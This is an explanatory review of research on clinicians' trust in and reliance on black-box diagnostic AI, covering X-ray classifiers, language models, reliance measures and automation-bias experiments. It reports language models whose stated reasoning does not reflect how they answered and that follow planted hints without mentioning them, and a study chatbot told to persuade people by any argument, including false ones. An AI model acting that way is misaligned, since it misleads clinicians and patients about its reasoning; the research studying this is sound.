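# Trust in black-box clinical AI and the effect of showing several model outputs

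## What would it mean to trust a diagnostic AI to the right degree?

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that help clinicians suggest diagnoses, adjust drug doses or predict how a cancer will respond to chemotherapy. Many now use machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts the diagnostic rules from large numbers of past cases instead of people writing them by hand. These programs can be very accurate, but many are black boxes, meaning that users cannot see how they get from input to answer. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that clinicians who cannot see how a tool works struggle to know when to rely on it and when to go with their own judgement. One proposed remedy is to show clinicians several machine answers to the same case, so that the system acts more like an advisor than an oracle. Judging whether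 this works requires a definition of good use of an AI's advice.

### An image classifier and a language model

One kind of program for labelling chest X-rays uses a neural network to compute a score from the pixels for each of a dozen or so possible findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, and flags those whose score passes a threshold. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes traditional classifiers of this kind as giving the radiologist a list of predicted abnormalities without explanation. Chest X-ray AI is already in routine use. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports on 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe where such software analysed 494,688 images between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists reviewed the images, 4,288 examinations went on to follow-up,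 and doctors found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers.

A radiologist would learn little about the network's reasons from reading its millions of numerical weights. A network can be right for a bad reason, and the radiologist sees the same diagnosis either way. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues about a classifier for collapsed lungs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, it scored 0.940 on images that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.770 on images without one. To some extent, the network was recognising patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which a classifier picks up the hospital code stamped in the corner of the image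 and then fails without any visible sign at the next hospital.

The usual way to help clinicians judge whether to trust an output is a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most influenced it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers and tested them at the original hospital and at external sites in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the classifiers' flags were wrong. On a benchmark set from Stanford, the peak of the better model's heatmap fell inside the correct area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Adding the heatmaps to the model's own confidence barely helped identify the wrong flags. These were research models, so their error rates are weak evidence about any commercial product. The heatmaps' failure is harder to dismiss because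 it held across two quite different network designs.

When a clinician types a description of a patient into a language model, it returns a list of possible diagnoses with a paragraph of reasoning, but that reasoning need not describe how the model reached the diagnosis. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and asked for step-by-step reasons. They then blanked out the material behind one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. When the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and two of the three almost never mentioned the hint.

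The removal test is not conclusive by itself, because a sound diagnosis usually rests on several findings and should survive the loss of one. The results with hints are more damaging. On the other side, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on inpatient cases and found a high rank correlation (0.85) between marks for reasoning and marks for diagnosis. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the reasons produced the diagnoses. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 exam questions, found that the explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones.

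Hildt borrows Jenna Burrell's list of what makes software opaque: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and complexity. The X-ray classifier is opaque mainly because it is complex. Radiologists would not understand it any better if its makers published every weight. A commercial language model is also secret, since the company keeps the weights private. It also gives a fluent account of its reasoning that may or may not be accurate, a source of opacity that Burrell's list doesn't include.

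### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues use a standard definition from Lee and See, in which trusting a system means expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Trust in this sense is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice.

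People's trust in a tool often doesn't match their reliance on it. A junior doctor on a night shift may follow a tool she thinks is mediocre because there is nobody else to ask, while a consultant may think highly of the same tool and still overrule it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that it also may not show whether people follow the advice when they should.

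Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Hildt describes an apparent case of under-reliance in Copenhagen, where software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, the software had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests dispatchers recognised. Hildt suspects that the lack of explanations for the alerts contributed, along with false alarms, but no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons.

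Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of doing one's own checking. It produces over-reliance, but a clinician can also over-rely on a tool after checking a case carefully and being persuaded by a wrong answer. The goal is calibrated reliance (many papers call it appropriate reliance), which means judging case by case, following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Most of the difficulty is in judging individual cases, because a clinician may know that a tool is right 85% of the time and still not know whether it is right about a particular patient.

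### A calibrated model does not make a calibrated user

"Calibrated" has a second meaning in this field, which describes the model alone. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80%. Clinicians can still rely on such a model too much or too little. If it assigns 80% to its answer in each of 100 cases, a clinician who accepts every answer over-relies 20 times, and one who rejects every answer under-relies 80 times.

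Good probabilities help because users can see which outputs to check more carefully. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the model's confidence was the best single predictor of wrong flags in five of six comparisons, but only a modest one. For one classifier at the Vietnamese hospitals, keeping only the more confident half of the flags cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%. A threshold that works at one hospital can also fail at another. With the threshold unchanged, the same classifier detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at its original hospital and under 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked the Stanford images well.

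Clinicians also have a calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined it in 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. This association is small and doesn't establish cause, but it makes sense because deciding whether to take advice requires judging oneself as well as the advisor.

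### How experimenters measure reliance

Measuring how advice changes a decision requires knowing what the person would have decided without it. Most experiments therefore use a judge-advisor design, in which the participant answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence. The number that recruited lay people or crowd workers was also 20, so most findings from this method concern people who are not experts in the task.

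Cases where the participant and the AI agree from the start reveal nothing about reliance, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain, because nobody can tell whether the participant used the advice or would have given that answer anyway. What remains are the disagreements. If the AI is right, the participant can switch (good) or stay put (under-reliance). If the participant is right, staying put is good and switching is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turned these outcomes into two measures in 2023:

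- Relative AI reliance is the number of times people switch to correct advice, divided by the number of times they were wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times people keep a correct answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of times they were right and the advice was wrong.

A perfect user would score 1, or 100%, on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so the physicians followed about two-thirds of the good advice they needed and about a third of the bad advice they could have rejected.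 Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the design has a weakness, because some people would improve on a second look at the question even without advice.

### Relying less is not the same as judging better

Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 40 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 30 of them and the clinician in the other 10. The hospital tries two ways of displaying the AI's advice.

| | Display A | Display B |
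|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (of 30) | 24 | 18 |
| Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice (of 10) | 3 | 7 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Errors of over-reliance | 7 | 3 |
| Errors of under-reliance | 6 | 12 |
| Final answers right (of 40) | 27 | 25 |

Display B more than halves over-reliance, but the clinician gets fewer answers right because she now also rejects a good deal of correct advice. Reporting only over-reliance would therefore make display B look like a success. Reporting only relative AI reliance would mislead in the other direction, because display A scores better on that measure, which leaves out the seven correct answers that the clinician gave up, so both measures are needed. Similarly, in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an experiment on AI roles, an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased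 under-reliance.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the last row of the table as a measure, which it calls accuracy with initial disagreement. But this measure depends heavily on how good the AI is. If the AI is right in a share *p* of disagreements, the share of right final answers is *p* times relative AI reliance plus (1 − *p*) times relative self-reliance. With the rates in the table, display A scores higher only when *p* is above two-thirds, and here it is three-quarters. Display B would score higher with a weaker AI, or with one whose strengths overlap more with the clinician's. Even with the original numbers, B is better if an error of over-reliance does more than one and a half times the harm of an error of under-reliance. And a clinician who followed the AI in all 40 cases would get 30 right, more than with either display.

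These numbers reflect two separate things: how often the clinician follows the AI and how well she chooses when to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates how much that choice matters. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of its predictions they reject.

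*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the two by comparing real users with an ideal user who follows the AI equally often but always on the best occasions. The paper sets its benchmark at the best result the available information allows. For the 40 cases, a simpler version assumes that the ideal user can spot every wrong answer, which nobody could do in practice. Under display A, the clinician switches 31 times (24 rightly, 7 wrongly). An ideal user with 31 switches would get 39 cases right, so the clinician loses 1 case by following the AI too often and 12 by failing to tell right advice from wrong. Under display B, she switches 21 times. An ideal user with 21 switches would get 31 cases right, so she loses 9 cases by following the AI too seldom and 6 by misjudging its advice. Display B made her better at judging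 the advice but too reluctant to take it.

Real data from the study by Chanda and colleagues show the same kind of trade-off. When physicians thought at least one citation supported the model's answer, they were much more likely to switch to it, whether it was right or wrong. They switched to 77% of the correct advice but kept only 35% of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. When they saw no support, they switched to 34% of the correct advice and kept 92% of their own correct answers. The figures for keeping correct answers rest on only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the study can't establish that the citations caused the shift.

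The central question about displays with several outputs is whether they help clinicians tell right advice from wrong or merely change how much clinicians rely on the AI. If they help, clinicians should switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If they only change reliance, agreement among the outputs might make any advice more persuasive, and disagreement might make all of it suspect. As Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, accuracy alone cannot show which has happened, because a team can become more accurate simply by accepting more of a good AI's advice.

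## How do clinicians come to trust a tool whose reasoning they cannot see?

Clinicians come to a display with some willingness to depend on the system, whether it shows one output or several. When they can't follow the system's reasoning, that willingness must have another source. Most of what researchers know about it comes from asking people how much they trust the system. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies in which people and AI systems shared healthcare tasks, and only 57 of the studies measured trust. Most used questionnaires (41 studies), and some used interviews or similar methods (19). Fewer looked at behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI (17), and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's accuracy.

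Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 volunteers who work mostly in intensive care and emergency medicine at one American health system. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and the median answer on reliability was neutral. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. But only 22 had ever used AI in their clinical work, so most were describing what they would want from a tool rather than how they came to trust one.

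People closer to working tools seem less troubled by the lack of an explanation. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 health professionals in cancer care and one medical AI developer. The interviewees did not see the lack of an explanation as a major obstacle in diagnosis from images. This is likely because a radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked and judge it, whereas a doctor warned that a patient is about to deteriorate has nothing comparable to look at. A feeling of understanding can also mislead clinicians, as some of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed found that explanations led them to over-rely on the AI.

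### Where trust comes from without an explanation

The most obvious substitute for an explanation is evidence that the tool works, preferably on the hospital's own patients. The interviewees in cancer care wanted large, well-run studies, and one of a Swedish region's five criteria for adopting a tool is that it can be tested in-house. Some interviewees complained that hospitals in different cities of the same region had to validate the same tool again. The complaint is understandable, but there is good reason to repeat the validation, because the X-ray classifier missed nearly every case of fluid in the lungs when it was tried at a new hospital.

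Published test scores only partly predict what doctors will think of a tool. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to judge analyses of clinical cases by language models and by other doctors. The physicians thought models were more capable when they scored higher on standard medical benchmarks, but the effect shrank as scores rose.

Experience with a tool also builds trust, perhaps even when the tool does not deserve it. Khumalo and Alaqra heard that scepticism faded as people saw results, and that clinicians who start out anxious about using AI can later become uneasy about any exam it has not reviewed. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 17 of the 22 users were at least moderately confident in AI recommendations. Users were not significantly more likely than non-users to trust AI with a stable patient, but the sample was too small to rule out a real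 difference. Experience teaches clinicians about a tool's accuracy only if they find out when it was wrong. A radiologist who accepts a mistaken all-clear may not learn of the missed tumour until a year later, if at all.

Without that feedback, clinicians often check the tool against their own first impression. Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 80 people about software that infers mental states from phones and wearable devices. The group included 20 clinicians, teenagers, their caregivers and developers. Rai and colleagues call agreement with what people already believe a dominant factor in trust, but only 6 of the 20 clinicians mentioned agreement with their own beliefs and experience, and 8 mentioned agreement with other trusted sources, such as established diagnostic criteria.

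Clinicians can reasonably check a tool against their first impression, up to a point. Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a tool on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 74% of cases and be right in 97% of those. In the 26% of cases where they disagree, the tool will be right about 69% of the time. A clinician who trusts the tool only when it agrees with her will feel well supported, but her decisions won't improve, because she'll reject its advice in the cases where it could have corrected her. Rai and colleagues warn of the same danger, which they call confirmation bias.

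Clinicians also base their trust on colleagues and institutions. One clinician told Rai and colleagues that it would help "if people that I trust and respect were using it". Another said that patients ask questions about a tool from Google or Amazon but none about one from the VA, the American health service for veterans. The way an institution introduces a tool also affects trust. Khumalo and Alaqra describe radiologists who resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early enough, even though other hospitals had accepted it. Relying on colleagues is sensible because no individual doctor can validate every product, but it is only as reliable as the colleagues' evidence. A whole department can end up trusting a tool because everyone assumes that someone else has checked it.

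Clinicians also trust a tool more readily when they make the final decision. A nurse practitioner interviewed by Darla and colleagues said of any supportive tool that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". Ten of 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to a change of treatment over one that made them opt out. The two alerts also differed in wording, so the choice to opt in may not explain the preference. The survey suggests that clinicians are least willing to give up control when the patient is very ill. While 75% would trust AI with a stable patient on a ward, 47% would trust it with a deteriorating patient and 44% with a critically ill patient in intensive care.

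However, five interviewees who worked through an imagined case of septic shock were more open to AI help with complex decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure, than with routine first steps. The sample is too small to settle much, but perhaps clinicians want help where they are unsure and dislike it where they already have a protocol to follow. Either way, giving clinicians the final say protects patients only if they use it, and some of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees had seen colleagues click through the AI's results because checking them took longer.

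Strong and colleagues cite two studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw a system err, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. Such a drop is an overreaction if the clinician already knew that the tool is wrong in one case out of ten. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tracked trust question by question among American students who discussed reasoning puzzles with a chatbot and then learned the right answer. When the chatbot was right only half the time, the share of students who adopted its answer in a disagreement fell from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth.

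There is less evidence on how trust recovers after a mistake. It may survive better when the user can see and fix the mistake. Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees were relaxed about software that outlines organs on a scan, because a radiologist can easily redraw a bad outline. A wrong diagnosis from an opaque model is harder to forgive, since the doctor can't tell whether the next diagnosis will be wrong in the same way.

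### Is a good record enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record justifies trust in a system that nobody can explain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that it can justify believing the output. They draw on the idea from the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Evidence that an algorithm is such a process includes tests against known cases, checks that results hold up when conditions change, expert judgement and a history of successful use. They add that a reliable output may justify a belief about the patient, but the doctor still has to deliberate about what to do.

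One difficulty with this view is that reliability is always measured over some group of cases. A tool that is right for 95% of a hospital's patients may do much worse for patients with an unusual anatomy or those scanned on an old machine. A clinician also can't tell from the overall record which outputs to reject. Defenders of relying on a good record can answer that current explanations don't help much either, given how poorly heatmaps identified wrong flags on chest X-rays. That is a fair criticism of current explanations, but it doesn't show that better ones couldn't help.

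Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust is a relationship with someone who can respond to our dependence and betray it. A doctor who doesn't bother to read a thermometer lets the patient down in a way that a faulty thermometer cannot. Hatherley worries that if doctors have to rely on AI, patients will end up depending on something that can't be trustworthy in this sense. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Lee and See's definition of trust doesn't require this kind of relationship and can therefore apply to a machine. Settling the definition would still leave the practical question of who is accountable to the patient.

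Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine that question through an imagined case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to watch and wait. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding again, and clinical guidelines allow either course.

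Other writers have proposed that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should defer to it, overrule it or ask a second doctor. The argument for deference is that the system has learned from the judgements of many experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that doctors must be able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment when the patient asks for them, and that the doctor may have learned things from talking to the patient that the system never received. They don't reject any of the three responses outright, but they deny that any one of them fits every disagreement. Their argument is strongest for treatment choices like this one, where the answer depends partly on what the patient fears most. It is weaker when the question is whether a scan shows a clot, because the doctor and the AI are then assessing the same fact.

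Alex John London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies people's moods. If doctors may prescribe lithium because trials show that it helps, then knowing how something works can't be a general condition for using it in medicine, which supports Durán and Jongsma.

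The comparison with drugs also raises the standard that a black box has to meet. A doctor who prescribes lithium can find out who took part in the trials, how many improved and what side effects they had. She can compare her patient with those people and explain her choice, even though she can't describe the chemistry. An X-ray classifier could come with similar facts, such as its accuracy by age group and type of scanner, but a system that recommends a drug for a condition in which the drug is untested could not. Lithium also stays the same from one hospital to another, whereas a classifier's accuracy can collapse, so trials of an AI need repeating in a way that drug trials usually don't.

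The drug example weakens Hatherley's argument less than it first appears to. Patients who take lithium trust the people who tested, approved and prescribed it. The drug's lack of accountability does no harm because those people can answer for it. The same arrangement could work for AI, provided the doctor can give a reason beyond the computer's recommendation. "It was right for 95 in 100 patients like you" would be a reason, if the hospital had the data to support it.

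### Doctors do not always act on the trust they report

These arguments concern the trust clinicians ought to have. The trust they report is also an unreliable guide to what they do. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that has become a standard example, although it predates today's language models. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts had written all of them, but a randomly assigned half of the participants were told that the advice came from an AI, and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

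Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The label lowered their ratings about half as much as actual errors in the advice did. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label. The label also had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Whichever label they saw, radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice, and 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly.

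Every participant saw advice on every case, so these figures include some doctors who would have made the same mistakes without it. This matters less for the comparison between labels, because the cases and advice were the same under both. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change decisions, or that some radiologists gave the ratings they thought they should.

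The experiments by Jones and colleagues go further, though with lay people and puzzles about physics, logic and probability. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, chosen because the student was unsure of it, the chatbot always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time. The students then rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, on a scale from 1 to 7. A second experiment with 128 students repeated the procedure without revealing the correct answers.

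| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students told the answers: adopted its fifth answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students told the answers: rating (of 7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Students not told: adopted its fifth answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Students not told: rating (of 7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

After seeing the chatbot get four out of four questions wrong, 61% of students still changed their minds on its advice. About 40% might have switched by chance because they were so unsure to begin with, so the chatbot's arguments accounted for perhaps 20 percentage points. The students rated the chatbot at the end, after learning whether the fifth answer was right, so they may have thought slightly better of it when they took its advice, though they had already seen it fail four times. Without feedback, the chatbot's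 record made no difference to what students did, which is a reason not to rely on experience alone.

A third experiment gives some grounds for optimism. The chatbot argued against students on a final question that they had answered correctly and with great confidence. Only 21% of those who had seen it fail four times gave in, not significantly more than chance would produce, compared with 48% of those who had received no feedback. These percentages are a poor guide to how often a doctor would follow a diagnostic tool, because doctors know far more about their patients than students know about physics puzzles, and the experimenters had told the chatbot to persuade people by any argument, including false ones. The results do suggest that a person can have good evidence that an advisor is unreliable and still follow it on a question where she has no firm view, as is often the case with hard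 diagnoses.

Strong and colleagues conclude that the studies they reviewed measured trust in too many different ways to establish the size, or even the direction, of this gap among clinicians.

### Disagreeing with the machine can be costly

A doctor may also follow an AI because overruling it could hurt her in a malpractice suit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented two simulated malpractice cases to mock juries. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, more often than when the AI had agreed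 with the radiologist. Bettelheim doesn't give the rates for agreement, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. A juror who knows how often an AI raises false alarms can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. Mock verdicts may not predict real ones, and there are few legal precedents, but doctors are already worried. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

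People imagining themselves as patients react in a similar way. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung cancer scan had found a small nodule. Participants were randomly assigned to read a report from a radiologist alone, from a radiologist and an AI that agreed, or from a radiologist who wanted either more or less testing than the AI recommended. In the version where the radiologist wanted less, the AI put the risk of cancer at 5–15% and recommended immediate further imaging, while the radiologist put it at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months.

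Agreement with the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.55 to 4.63 in the other three groups. Only 47.9% of participants would have followed that radiologist's recommendation, compared with 63% to 64.5% in the other groups. Some may simply have been frightened by the higher risk, whoever was right about it. But participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider (6.82 out of 10, compared with at least 7.45), so the AI's disagreement seems to have damaged the radiologist's standing too. The radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI was not rated lower in this way.

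*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports a smaller Penn State experiment in which 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. A second AI then agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation. Agreement made the doctor seem more credible, while disagreement made the doctor seem lazier and the medical situation less certain. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. It is hard to know how far this applies to a real doctor whom the patient has met, but the researchers' advice to tell the patient about the disagreement and explain its possible causes is sensible enough.

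The pressure from juries and patients is lopsided, since in both the malpractice cases and the lung scan experiment the radiologist suffered for finding less than the AI did. Her safest course is therefore to go along with the AI whenever it flags something, even if she is fairly sure it's wrong. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, with extra scans that cost money and frighten patients. There could be many such scans if tools in use raise false flags as often as the research classifiers tested by Chapagai and colleagues. A radiologist who orders one to avoid a lawsuit is relying on the AI without trusting it, and a better explanation or track record would not remove her reason for doing so.

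## How often do clinicians follow a single AI when it is wrong, and what reduces it?

Clinicians follow wrong AI advice even in experiments, where nobody can sue them, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole reason. Experimenters usually plant errors in an AI's advice and see how the clinicians' answers change. The results range from no visible effect on very experienced readers of brain scans to a gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers of mammograms. This variation comes partly from the clinicians and partly from how the experimenters set up the comparison.

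### Experiments with planted errors

The most dramatic figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. To build trust in the system, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

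This gap is between wrong and right advice, so it includes both the help radiologists got from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones. The run of 10 correct suggestions also probably encouraged them to trust the AI before it began making errors in 30% of cases. The experiment is good evidence that a confident suggestion can override a radiologist's reading, but weak evidence about how often this happens in a clinic.

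In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan that came closer to the way doctors now use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI, describes how 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the list of diagnoses, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

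Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group also put the right diagnosis first less often (in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%). These scores are averages over all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

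All the physicians in the trial used AI and had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without AI or whether the training helped. It shows only that wrong AI advice could still mislead them after 20 hours of training.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice learn from what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total, recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

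In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labeled "high sensitivity" or "low sensitivity". The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for "high sensitivity" patients and 51 for "low sensitivity" patients.

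The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the AI's mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients would, simply because fewer of them got the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups using only the patients who had taken the drug.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of "low sensitivity" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. This time patients with either label recovered equally often. But about twice as many "high sensitivity" patients took the drug and got better (roughly 16, compared with 8), and the physicians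 may have remembered those patients.

The task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, so it was reasonable to follow it at first, and the instructions didn't state whether anyone had tested the AI. It is troubling that the physicians changed their minds so little after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, so stated trust again failed to predict behaviour. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users who were not doctors.

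Clinicians may not notice that an AI is misleading them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the tool, but their confidence did not vary with whether the tool was right.

### Corrections can far outnumber new mistakes

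Researchers plant many errors to have enough to measure how people react. A hospital would hope to buy a more accurate tool, which would have a very different balance of good and harm.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear doctors, from junior residents to professors, to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again, this time seeing the predictions of an AI that was right about the main diagnosis in 95 of them. Across the 1,300 pairs of answers, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong.

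In 33 of the 46 cases where a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis, the AI had agreed with that diagnosis, so the doctor can't have changed it by following the AI. In the other 13, the doctor changed it after seeing the AI disagree. People who look at the same picture twice, three months apart, sometimes give different answers. That inconsistency, and whatever the doctors learned between sessions, may also account for some of the 384 improvements.

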